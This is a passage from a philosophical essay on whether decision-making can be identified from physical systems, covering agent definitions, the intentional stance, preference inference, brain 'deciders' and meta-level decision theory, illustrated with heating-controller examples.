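Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, keep the mechanism variables but argue that utilities shouldn't be variables. Suppose one person wants as many bicycles as possible to exist, and another wants as few as possible. If each had a utility variable, we couldn't change one while holding the other fixed, because the variables' values are logically connected. The paper therefore defines a utility as a function of the ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles, so two people can care about the same variable in opposite ways.

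On their account, a mechanism is an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality if it responds as that standard allows, whatever the other mechanisms are. Their main standard is best response, which requires the mechanism to maximise expected utility given all the others. The learning controller qualifies if its utility function is closeness to 20 degrees. But we have to supply this function, whereas Kenton and colleagues' algorithm discovers that the temperature matters without being given a goal.

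If a utility function gives every outcome the same value, any behaviour maximises it, so everything is an agent by the basic definition. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two situations. The fixed-rule controller is only a trivial agent, because its rule never changes.

Jørgensen and colleagues use these definitions to work out when a group of agents is itself an agent. Some AI systems consist of a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor", which uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm identifies these as two agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's is the accuracy of the prediction. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that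 a simpler model with one reward-seeking agent would also be accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this by showing that any change to a mechanism in the simpler model corresponds to a change in the detailed model that has a matching effect.

They also prove that combining mechanisms that never respond to changes in any other mechanism doesn't produce a non-trivial agent, as long as the simpler model keeps different inputs to the combined mechanism distinct. Connecting a building full of fixed-rule controllers therefore wouldn't produce one.

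A group may also resemble an agent only approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their predictions had 88.6 per cent less error than a prediction of no change when the median vote determined the level, but 9.3 per cent more when a randomly chosen citizen's preference did. These figures are only illustrative, since the simulation assumes a simple formula for what citizens and countries want.

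The definition of a non-trivial agent requires only that behaviour varies, not that it varies because of what it achieves, so it excludes less than it seems to. Suppose the ice under the mouse becomes more slippery when the cellar gets colder. The mechanism for slipping then responds to the mechanism for the cellar's temperature. If we assign the ice a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, any response is a best response, so the ice counts as a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes it, because the ice would become more slippery in the cold even if nothing depended on where the mouse ended up.

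## Can any physical process be read as making decisions?

The ice under the mouse counted as an agent only because we could give it a utility function that made its behaviour optimal. Although this looks like cheating, some philosophers think we do much the same thing whenever we attribute beliefs and goals to each other. The difference, in their view, is that such attributions help us understand people but not ice. If they are right, decision theory might tell us what a decision is. A decision would be any event that counts as a choice when we interpret a system as rational.

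### The intentional stance

Dennett describes several ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its physical makeup. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do what best serves those wants. If you know that a friend hates getting wet and has seen the forecast, you can predict that she will bring an umbrella without knowing anything about her neurons. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs.

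Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, which we couldn't explain by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Their game-playing computer is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but it takes only a few words to say that it wants to win.

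This network can play well without looking ahead. It just turns positions into moves, as the fixed-rule controller turns temperatures into switch settings. So the intentional stance can be useful for a system that would fail the adaptation test.

### Radical interpretation

Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for the task of understanding a speaker whose language is completely unknown. The interpreter can't tell what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, and she can't find out what he believes without understanding his sentences. Davidson thought she could begin only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. In later work he added desires, using Jeffrey's theory. The interpreter starts with the speaker's preferences about which sentences are true, and tries to work out his credences, desires and the meanings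 of his sentences together.

In a 1974 paper, Lewis instead supposed that the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and wants to know what he believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed that Karl's beliefs and desires should be ones that a person with his history could reasonably have, and should make sense of what he does. Decision theory is the standard for the second requirement. If an attribution implies that Karl constantly acts against his own expected utility, the interpreter should look for a better one.

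We could find Karl's choices in the same way. Whether his arm went up because he decided to wave or because of a spasm would depend on whether the best overall interpretation gives him a reason to wave. An interpreter wouldn't need a list of his actions in advance, because she could try several lists and keep the one that makes the most sense of him.

This is probably the most promising way to derive decisions from decision theory. But Lewis's interpreter relies on knowing what a person could reasonably believe and want, and we have no such knowledge about a stream. If we drop that requirement so that the method applies to everything, we need to know how much the standard of rationality rules out by itself.

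### Reading beliefs off the states of a machine

Biehl and Virgo (2022) try to answer this question precisely in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. Their systems are machines whose internal state determines their output. At each step, a machine receives an input and moves to a new state, perhaps partly at random.

To interpret the machine, we invent a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem that unfolds over time in a world whose condition the agent can't see directly. The POMDP specifies how likely each action is to change that condition, what the agent is likely to sense, and how much reward each action earns in each condition. We also need a map that assigns a credence about the hidden condition to each of the machine's internal states. The interpretation has to meet two requirements.

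The machine must update like a Bayesian. If it moves from one state to another after an input, the credence we assign to the new state must be what Bayes' theorem gives when we start from the old credence and take account of the machine's action and the input. Biehl and Virgo's example uses a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The world has two hidden conditions, and the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we interpret as its credence in condition 1. Suppose the number is 0 and the machine produces action 1. According to the POMDP, the two conditions are then equally likely at the next step, and input 1 has a probability of 0.2 in condition 1 and 0.6 in condition 2. If input 1 arrives, the credence in condition 1 should become

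(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

and the machine's number does change to 0.25.

In each state, the machine's output must also be the optimal action for an agent with the credence we have assigned, taking future rewards into account. Sondik's solution is to take action 1 when the credence is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and the machine does this.

Neither requirement involves the machine's actual surroundings. Biehl and Virgo ask only whether the machine's beliefs and actions are consistent with each other, so the machine may be completely wrong about the world. They distinguish this from Dennett's test of whether the interpretation improves our predictions.

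The fixed-rule controller easily meets both requirements. We can interpret it as wanting cold rooms heated and warm rooms left alone, learning from the thermometer which kind of room it is in, and believing that its switch controls a heater. This interpretation still holds if an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner instead, because we can say that the controller now has a false belief about its switch and never corrects it.

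Oddly, the learning controller may do worse, because Biehl and Virgo accept only exact Bayesian updating and the controller's averages may only approximate it. An ideal learner unsure what the switch did might also flip it now and then to find out, which the controller never does.

But both controllers, and any other machine of this kind, have a much simpler interpretation, in which the hidden world has only one possible condition and every action earns the same reward. The machine then has nothing to update, and whatever it does is optimal, as with the ice. The two requirements don't rule out this interpretation.

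### Goals and beliefs in one package

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a stronger result about a similar framework, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the proofs. They assume that a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs and wants to find every way of treating it as an agent. The theorist describes a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary world that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. This world also produces a signal of success or failure at each step, which the system never observes. Under this interpretation, the system's goal is to make it as likely as possible that success occurs at least once. If no other way of behaving would make that more likely, the theorist may attribute this world to the system as what it believes in and cares about.

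Every system can be interpreted as making decisions in at least one way, though that interpretation may be trivial. For example, in a world where success is impossible, all behaviour is equally good.

We might therefore demand a world in which the system's behaviour is *uniquely* best. This excludes trivial worlds and systems that behave randomly. A coin-tosser's chance of success is an average of the chances she would get from following different fixed rules, so if tossing a coin is optimal, at least one fixed rule must be just as good. But the demand excludes nothing else. For any deterministic system, we can imagine a world in which it can no longer succeed once it does anything different. The fixed-rule controller is the only ideal agent for a world in which it receives a permanent penalty if it ever leaves the switch off below 19 degrees or on at any higher temperature. The same is true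 of a stone, if we treat its positions as outputs.

McGregor and colleagues compare this result to the classic representation theorems, but it starts from behaviour instead of preferences. It also determines much less, since very different teleo-environments can fit the same behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues also found that the beliefs we attribute to a system may have to depart from ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once in two steps and has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the first. If she succeeds, she enters world X, where action A would bring another success. If she fails, she enters world Y, where action B would bring her first success. She can't tell the two worlds apart. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning she should be 90 per cent confident that she is in X, but she should still choose B, because it raises her chance of succeeding at least once from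 0.9 to 1. To explain her choice at the second step by a belief, without mentioning the past, we should attribute to her the belief she would have if she knew she had failed. They call this *value-laden filtering*, because what she cares about affects how her attributed beliefs change. We can restore ordinary updating by describing a world in which success can happen only once, so the division between her beliefs and her goal is partly our choice.

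Systems with limited memories can be even harder to interpret. For example, a driver may live off the second exit of a motorway but be unable to remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. If she tosses a coin at each exit, she has a one in four chance of getting home, so her best behaviour is random. In a version of this problem, McGregor and colleagues show that no beliefs attributed to the driver would change by value-laden filtering as she goes along.

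They don't think all attributions are equally good. They doubt it would ever be useful to say that someone believes she must act exactly as she does, but their framework doesn't yet provide a way to rank interpretations.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as a *device*, which responds to its inputs by a fixed and possibly noisy rule, with describing it as an *agent*, which has a goal and usually chooses the best way to reach it. They give each kind of description a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' theorem to infer which better explains the system's behaviour.

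The test used a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. An agent could aim for any one of the balloons and might sometimes make mistakes. The scores below measure how surprising each path would be, so lower scores are better. Each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
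|---|---|---|
| **Ran in circles** | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| **Went straight to a balloon** | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| **Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away** | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| **Moved at random for 100 steps** | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A triangle that went straight to a balloon was over 900 times more likely to be an agent than a device. A triangle that moved inefficiently also counted as an agent, because its balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. But the verdict depends on what we assume agents are like. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If agents could change their goals, it scored 30.3 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, where lower scores meant a better fit, so it counted as an agent. If they couldn't, its score as an agent rose to 92.1, so it counted as a device.

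It also depends on which goals and rules we allow. For a more general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest writing each description as a computer program and halving its prior probability for every extra bit. If a device description of the fixed-rule controller took 20 bits and an agent description took 22, and both predicted its behaviour perfectly, the controller would be four times as likely to be a device as an agent. In a slightly different programming language, the two lengths might be reversed.

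Counting only the length of the program, and not how long it takes to run, creates a further problem. A single program could contain instructions for finding the best action for any goal, and we could describe any agent as a device by adding its goal to that program. The device description would then be longer than the agent description by at most the length of those instructions, however sophisticated the agent was. We could penalise slow programs as well, but this would favour agents unfairly, because the time they spend planning would not be counted. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by making complicated goals less probable. The method is useful for comparing descriptions once we have settled questions like how to treat running time and complicated goals, but we can't settle them by watching the system.

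### One behaviour, many goals

So far we have assumed that agents are good at getting what they want. If we aren't sure of this, we can fit many more goals to the same behaviour. Here are some explanations of the fixed-rule controller when connected to a heater.

| Goal | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| **Room close to 20 degrees** | takes the best option |
| **Room far from 20 degrees** | takes the worst option |
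| **Switch on below 19 degrees, otherwise off** | takes the best option |
| **None** | follows its rule regardless |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is a general problem. They ask whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They define a *planner* as anything that turns a goal into behaviour, so a person's planner includes all of their skills and biases. Any goal fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the goal and produce that behaviour anyway. This is true even if we know what the person would do in every situation, so more observations don't help.

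Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. By their argument, it wouldn't rule out even an explanation nobody would seriously suggest, such as that the walker wants to get wet and always picks the worst way of doing so.

If a goal and a planner together fit the walker's behaviour, running the planner on the goal produces that behaviour. We can therefore turn a program for the pair into a program for her behaviour by adding a few lines, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. We can also turn a program for her behaviour into a pair by adding a few lines that state that she wants nothing and behaves that way regardless. This empty pair is therefore almost as simple as any pair could be. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives a pair about as simple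 as the original, because we only have to add two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation we would consider sensible is much more complicated than the empty one. It would have to distinguish what a person wants from her mistakes, and specify how large each mistake is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and this seems to affect chocolate more than wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked which answers to Allais's problem were rational, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

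These results depend on the programming language, since we could invent one in which the sensible explanation can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann say we should use a reasonable language, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one.

The argument about people's biases doesn't apply to the learning controller. Its program contains a target and instructions for pursuing it, so the sensible explanation of its behavior may be as simple as any other. But an empty explanation would be only a few lines longer, which is too small a difference to show that the controller has a goal.

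People do often work out correctly what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. Lewis's requirement that Karl's desires be reasonable is an assumption of this kind. If we also assume that agents usually take the best option, we can rule out the interpretation that the controller wants the room to be far from 20 degrees. But "switch on below 19 degrees" still fits its behavior, and so does a goal that values all outcomes equally.

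### Ruling out the empty interpretations

McGregor and colleagues' theorem shows that banning goals that every behaviour satisfies is not enough, because we would also need to ban goals that amount to doing whatever the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues exclude goals about a system's own actions for this reason. But actions usually affect things outside the system, and goals can be about those effects instead. Rather than saying that the fixed-rule controller wants its switch on below 19 degrees, we could say it wants the heater's element to glow whenever the room is below 19 degrees. This goal is about the world outside the controller, but it seems just as empty.

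Dennett's own test is more demanding. If we already know the controller's rule, we learn nothing by adding that it wants the element to glow. But then whether something has a goal seems to depend on who is watching. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything we do from physics. They would never need the intentional stance, yet he thought they would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders some shares, the Martians can predict the movements of his fingers, but they may not notice that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

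This reply works well for stockbrokers but not for the fixed-rule controller. The controller has only one way of warming a room, so there is no wider pattern for the Martians to miss.

A third possibility is to examine the system's internal workings. Biehl and Virgo already do this, and it didn't prevent trivial interpretations, so we also need the attributed goal to play a causal role in the mechanism. Suppose an engineer raises the number stored in each heating controller by 2. With a heater, both controllers keep the room warmer. With an air conditioner, the learning controller still keeps the room warmer once it has adapted, because it compares its estimates with the new target. The fixed-rule controller makes rooms at 20 degrees colder, because it now runs the air conditioner where it previously would not have. Only the learning controller's number therefore works like a goal for the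 room, since raising it makes the room warmer with either device.

This seems a better test for attributing a goal than simplicity, but it may be too strict. AlphaGo's network may contain no separate part that we could change to make it try to lose, and a person's goals may be spread throughout her brain.

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) argues that goals can matter to a creature only if its parts influence each other enough to form a single whole. She describes simulated creatures, each with at most two sensors, two motors and four other elements, that evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had evolved perfect performance. Six of these had feedback loops in their networks. In the others, signals travelled in only one direction, which can't produce the kind of whole Albantakis requires. "It tries to catch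 the small blocks" describes both kinds of creature equally well, so on her account, whether a creature has goals of its own would depend on how it is built as well as on what it does.

She relies on integrated information theory, a controversial theory of consciousness. Even if we accept the theory, we have only found something that might have a goal. The feedback loop in her example forms a whole with just two elements, and she thinks they could at best register something like "same" or "different". Neither is the goal of catching small blocks.

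### Does a brain need a decider?

Looking inside a system wouldn't help us identify its decisions if there were none to find. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, the neuroscientist Thomas James criticises the usual picture of a brain that senses, then decides, then acts. He argues that neural mechanisms cause both our decisions and our actions, and that because the two occur together, we wrongly infer that the decisions cause the actions.

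In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, James argues that the senses and the muscles have their own mechanisms in the brain, but the supposed decision stage between them has none. He compares a decision to an object's centre of mass, which is useful in calculations but can't push anything. He also describes a wall-following robot that appears to have a strategy, though its designers gave it only a few simple connections between sensors and motors. Finally, he thinks a central controller in the brain would be like a little person, who would need another little person in her head, and so on forever.

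James accepts that people make decisions, in the sense that this is a helpful description of their behaviour, but he denies that a brain needs a special process for making them. This is close to Dennett's view, and if it is right, there may be nothing more to a decision than a good interpretation of behaviour.

The robot shows that something can look purposeful to a casual observer without having a decision process, but not that people lack such a process when they do things that no simple rule explains. When Orseau and colleagues had one of their triangles follow walls, it counted as a device because the simple rule "turn when you meet a wall" explained its path much better than any of the four goals. James limits his claims to the fairly simple choices that neuroscientists usually study and sets aside lengthy reasoning, so his claims may not apply to someone who spends an evening comparing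 two careers.

The argument about little people works only against a controller that is as clever as the whole person. The part of the learning controller that compares its two estimates doesn't need another decider inside it, because comparing two numbers is much easier than running a heating system.

James's argument about causes assumes that decisions aren't physical. Someone who thinks a decision is a neural event, or consists of several, can say it causes whatever those events cause. Another of James's comparisons suggests this. He says that "the university took action" is too vague to explain what happened during a campus protest, and that we should look at the meetings and phone calls instead. But if the university's decision to call the police consisted of those meetings and calls, then the decision did cause the police to come.

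James has a better case against separate stages. Cisek and Pastor-Bernier argue that animals acting in real time have to specify possible actions, value them, select between them and even start acting, all at the same time. An animal running from a predator can't stop to finish deciding. But we would still expect a decision process to involve valuing and selecting, even if these are spread through the brain and overlap with movement.

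James also draws on theories that explain behaviour by feedback loops, in which an organism acts to make what it senses match an internal set point. He contrasts this with a rock rolling downhill, which can't resist anything. The fixed-rule controller is a feedback loop of this kind, at least while it is connected to a heater. If such a loop is enough for having a purpose, the controller has a purpose. But it doesn't compare alternatives, so this gives us no reason to think it decides.

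### Drawing the boundary

All these methods apply to a system whose inputs and outputs someone has already identified. Orseau and colleagues state this assumption, as do Biehl and Virgo. But the laws of physics are the same inside and outside a person's skin, so those laws alone don't determine what counts as an input or an output.

If we draw the system's boundary around a heating controller, its input is a temperature and its output is a switch position. If we extend the boundary to include the heater and the room, the input is the weather and the output is the heat that escapes through the walls. Turning on the heater then happens inside the system and is no longer something the system does to its surroundings. The physical events are the same in both cases, but the candidates for decisions are different.

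Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that we have to pick out an entity before we can attribute a series of actions and perceptions to it, and that we probably need such a series before we can recognise a goal. He works with simple artificial universes such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. If we track a glider by matching a pattern at each moment with a pattern at the next, it may be unclear after two gliders collide which of them, if either, still exists.

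Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend through space and time. He proposes that a pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For example, half a living animal is much rarer than a whole one, so if you find the front half, you can expect to find the rest. But soap bubbles also meet this condition, and Biehl doesn't try to say which entities have goals.

Albantakis's theory also provides boundaries, but they exclude a creature's sensors and motors. The sensors receive nothing from the rest of the network and the motors send nothing back to it, so neither belongs to the integrated whole. In the creature with the feedback loop, the boundary encloses only two elements in the middle. If those two elements are the agent, the motors are part of its surroundings, and the agent causes the move left rather than directly performing it.

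Besides a correct boundary, an interpreter needs a set of things the system could have done, because calling behaviour optimal means comparing it with alternatives. McGregor and colleagues begin with a set of possible actions, and Biehl and Virgo begin with a set of possible outputs. For the heating controllers, the switch's two positions give us this set. For a falling stone, it is much less clear what to include. If the set contains only falling, the stone behaves optimally whatever its goal is. If we add hovering, the stone seems to have rejected an alternative, but only because we decided that it could hover.

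## Does a theory of how to decide avoid the assumption?

Decision theorists can compare ways of deciding as well as individual options. The walker could toss a coin, do what her brother does or calculate expected utilities, and some would serve her better than others. If we could explain what makes a way of deciding good, we might find out what deciding is without assuming it.

Writers use names like "meta-level" and "reflective" decision theory for several projects. Some writers study how long an agent should deliberate, and others study what she should do if she isn't sure which decision theory is correct. Still others design whole decision procedures and compare how well they perform. These projects need different inputs, so we have to look at them separately.

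### Ten more minutes of thought

Suppose the walker is about to leave with her umbrella, which is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Then she remembers she owns a light waterproof jacket. It would keep her dry with nothing to carry, which is worth 10, but she has forgotten where she put it. Thinking for ten more minutes would give her a 50 per cent chance of remembering, but the delay would reduce her utility by 2 units.

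| | Thinking would work (0.5) | Thinking wouldn't work (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop and take the umbrella** | 5 | 5 |
| **Think for ten more minutes** | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Thinking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, so she should keep thinking. If her chance of remembering were below 0.4, she should stop.

The calculation has the same form as the one about the umbrella. It needs options, states, probabilities and utilities, and she also has to measure lost minutes on the same scale as wet clothes. The calculation doesn't explain why she can choose to think for ten minutes but can't choose to remember where the jacket is.

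People often settle such questions without calculating anything. In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) describes a shopper called David who takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is badly dented or leaking. He checks the date on the milk, because bottles next to each other can have dates ten days apart. He opens the egg carton to look for cracks but doesn't turn it over, because the eggs fell on the floor the one time he tried. Weatherson thinks David can rationally ignore small risks, since an easier way of choosing can be worth some loss of expected utility. This departs from always taking the item with the highest expected utility, but the argument for it still depends on what each way of choosing requires and achieves.

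An engineer could also let the learning controller choose between relying on its old estimates and using some electricity to recalculate them. He would have to program "recalculate" and "don't recalculate" as alternatives, just as he did with "on" and "off". A physicist who described the device only in terms of voltages would have no more reason to call the recalculation a choice than to call the switch's movement one.

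### The regress

The walker's 50 per cent was a guess. She could spend a minute estimating her chances more carefully, but then she would have to decide whether the estimate was worth a minute. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin points out that we make every decision in some way, and choosing that way is a further decision. In daily life we stop somewhere, and Lin takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop. Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem at all.

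*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes the levels for someone saving for retirement. At the lowest level, her options are sums of money. The next level adds procedures for choosing a sum, and the third adds ways of choosing a procedure. Each addition seems as justified as the one before.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought in 1949 that a regress like this refuted the idea that intelligent action always comes from intelligent planning. Philippe Mongin replies in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) that some regresses are harmless. If the recommendation stops changing above some level, we can ignore all the higher levels. Mongin, who had analysed the regress with Bernard Walliser in 1988, illustrates it with a firm that has to pay the programmers who work out its best level of production.

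For example, suppose that wages are either low or high, and that the firm should produce 100 units when they are low and 60 when they are high. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to implement if it can lead to more distinct decisions. When wages are low, "always produce 100" gives the same output as the original rule and costs less, so the firm should adopt it. When wages are high, it should adopt "always produce 60" for the same reason. But a policy of choosing between these two rules according to the wage also has two possible results, so a policy of always choosing the same rule costs less, and the argument starts again. On Mongin's assumption, the regress never settles unless the same output is best at every wage.

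In this example, the firm always produces 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high, but the method it should use to reach these figures keeps changing from one level to the next. With other costs, the output could change too. Mongin concludes that optimising is sometimes irrational.

The regress gives us another reason to doubt that going up a level can explain decisions, because each new level requires more options and utilities. Mongin's firm starts with a set of possible outputs and a profit function. Each new level adds a set of rules to choose from and a function that gives their costs.

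### Lipman's fixed point

Savage noticed a related problem in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with his theory, even if doing so cost more than she could win. The economist Barton Lipman begins his paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) with Savage's remark.

In one of Lipman's examples, an agent chooses between $100 and a payment that is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She can see the number and knows what "prime" means, so her information determines the answer, but she hasn't worked it out. Lipman models her as uncertain between two states of the world, although one of them is logically impossible.

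Suppose she cares only about the expected amount of money and considers the two states equally likely. The mystery payment is then worth 0.5 × $200 = $100, the same as the certain payment. If she learned the answer first, she could take $200 in one state and $100 in the other, for an average of $150. A calculation that was sure to give her the answer would therefore be worth up to $50.

Once we add this calculation to her options, she has new things to be uncertain about, such as how long it will take or whether her calculator can do it. She could buy a book of algorithms to find out, so we should add buying the book, and she may be uncertain about that too. Lipman asks whether the list can ever include every way of reducing her uncertainty about the options on it. He calls such a list a *fixed point*, because applying the procedure for extending the list leaves it unchanged, just as pressing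 a calculator's square-root key leaves the number 1 unchanged.

Extending the list once for every whole number isn't generally enough. At any finite stage, the agent can ask only about uncertainties that came up at earlier stages. After all the finite stages, we can describe a procedure that performs one calculation from the first stage, another from the second, and so on without end, and this procedure wasn't on the list at any finite stage. Lipman therefore continues the construction using ordinal numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that this always eventually produces a complete list, provided there is a limit on how many aspects of her uncertainty one calculation can address. The limit can be a very large infinite number.

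The theorist constructs the list, so the agent doesn't have to think through any of this. Lipman argues that once the list is complete, we can assume the agent takes whichever option seems best to her. It is then consistent to say that someone with limited reasoning chooses the optimal procedure, if "optimal" means optimal in her own view.

The proof shows that a complete list exists, but not how to write one down. Lipman also takes the agent's impressions of each option as given, including her impressions of how useful various calculations would be. The construction starts with a set of actions she can perform, and without it there would be nothing to extend. He doesn't derive the connection between choosing and preferring either. He says we have to assume people choose what they perceive as best, because he can't see what else could explain their behaviour. His result removes an inconsistency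 in the theory of choice, but it can't be used to identify which events are choices.

Thorstad doubts that these endless lists have much to do with the problems people face. The effort of thinking about higher levels grows quickly, and the benefits soon diminish. In his view, a person faces several decision problems at once, one at each level where she has options, and we should judge her choice at each level separately.

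Thorstad gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She books the first room that meets these conditions. This may be a sensible way to save effort, but it could lead her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one. Thorstad would say that her procedure was rational but her booking wasn't. This seems right, and it means an ordinary choice doesn't need a justification at every higher level. But to apply this distinction, we need to know at which levels she has options.

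### Uncertainty between decision theories

Even someone who knows how long to think may not know whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that she weight each theory's evaluation of an option by her credence in that theory.

In the version of Newcomb's problem with a 90 per cent accurate predictor, taking one box is better by $799,000 according to evidential decision theory, and taking both is better by $1,000 according to causal decision theory. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident in causal decision theory and 1 per cent confident in evidential decision theory. The advantage of taking one box, weighted by her confidence in each theory, is 0.01 × $799,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $7,000, so she should take one box. If the closed box held either $2,000 or nothing, taking one box would be better by only $600 according to evidential decision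 theory, so she should take both.

To use this method, she needs a list of options, a credence in each theory, and each theory's evaluation of every option on a scale common to all the theories. Those evaluations depend on options and utilities.

She may also be unsure how to combine the theories, which starts another regress, but this one can converge. Suppose one theory values an option at 4 and another at 8, and she is unsure whether to give three quarters of the weight to the lower value or to the higher. The two methods give 5 and 7. If she is unsure in the same way about how to combine these results, she gets 5.5 and 6.5, and the values approach 6 as she continues. She would then know what the option is worth, but only because someone had already identified it as an option.

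### Testing whole procedures

The theorist Abram Demski distinguishes advising an agent from designing one. An adviser recommends an action in a particular situation, while a designer chooses a procedure for many situations and can judge it by its results.

Demski calls the adviser's starting point a *decision-point*. It consists of a subjective state *s*, which includes the agent's credences and utilities, and a set *A* of available actions. A decision procedure is a function that takes a pair (*s*, *A*) and returns a member of *A*. Demski defines a "decision problem" as a function from decision procedures to results, where a result is a world and a utility. We have been using "decision problem" for a table of options, states and outcomes, so we'll call Demski's version a *trial*.

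For example, a trial might make it rain 60 per cent of the time, supply the walker's credences and utilities, and offer a choice between taking and leaving the umbrella. A procedure that maximises expected utility would score 5, one that always left the umbrella would average 4, and one that tossed a coin would average 4.5. A trial can call the procedure several times, at different decision-points, but has no access to how it works.

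Some trials are unfair because they give the procedure a false description of its situation. In Sjölander's example, 42 per cent of smokers get cancer, compared with 18 per cent of non-smokers, because a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

Suppose that everyone in the population uses the same causal decision procedure and would enjoy smoking. They all smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, because smoking doesn't cause cancer. The cancer rate among smokers is then the same as in the whole population, 30 per cent rather than 42. If they all use an evidential procedure instead and avoid smoking because of the published figures, 30 per cent of non-smokers get cancer, not 18. In both cases, the published figures are false of a population in which everyone decides the same way.

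Demski calls a trial *calibrated* for a procedure if the credences it supplies match what happens when we use that procedure. He thinks we shouldn't criticise a procedure for responding badly to a description that its own behaviour makes false. A trial may be calibrated for one procedure and not for another, so we need a trial calibrated for both to compare them.

The requirement creates a problem for evidential decision theorists. If a procedure never chooses some action, a calibrated trial may have to give that action a probability of zero, and they then can't calculate its value by asking what is likely given that the agent takes it. Demski also accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances. He treats calibration as a simplification until we have a better account of how agents learn.

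This approach can help us choose between procedures, and Demski uses it to argue for updateless decision theory. On that theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything. But every decision-point already contains a set of available actions, and every trial returns a utility. Demski mentions that the subjective state might determine which actions are available, as on Herrmann's account of control, but that account needs desirabilities.

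Without these ingredients, we can't distinguish a decision procedure from any other function. A thermometer's readings would then count as decisions as easily as the fixed-rule controller's signals, which was the problem with Powell's definition. The designer also chooses which procedure to install, and this choice has options and utilities too.

### One agent or several?

Demski also approaches agents by starting from animals rather than designs. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Many features of an animal fit together as though they existed for common purposes, and its parts don't usually work against each other. Demski suggests that several decision-points belong to one agent when they share a purpose. Good advice to such an agent shouldn't set one of its decisions against another.

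He considers making this precise with the economists' notion of a Pareto improvement, a change that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The decision-points would count as in conflict if changing the procedure would be a Pareto improvement by the preferences at those points.

Suppose two learning controllers share a room at 20 degrees. One controls a heater and has a target of 22 degrees, and the other controls an air conditioner and has a target of 18. Either machine alone would change the temperature by 2 degrees in half an hour, and together they would leave it unchanged. Each controller loses 1 unit of utility for every degree between the room and its target, and half a unit for each machine running. The first number in each cell is the heater controller's utility, and the second is the air conditioner controller's.

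| | Air conditioner on | Air conditioner off |
|---|---|---|
| **Heater on** | −3, −3 | −0.5, −4.5 |
| **Heater off** | −4.5, −0.5 | −2, −2 |

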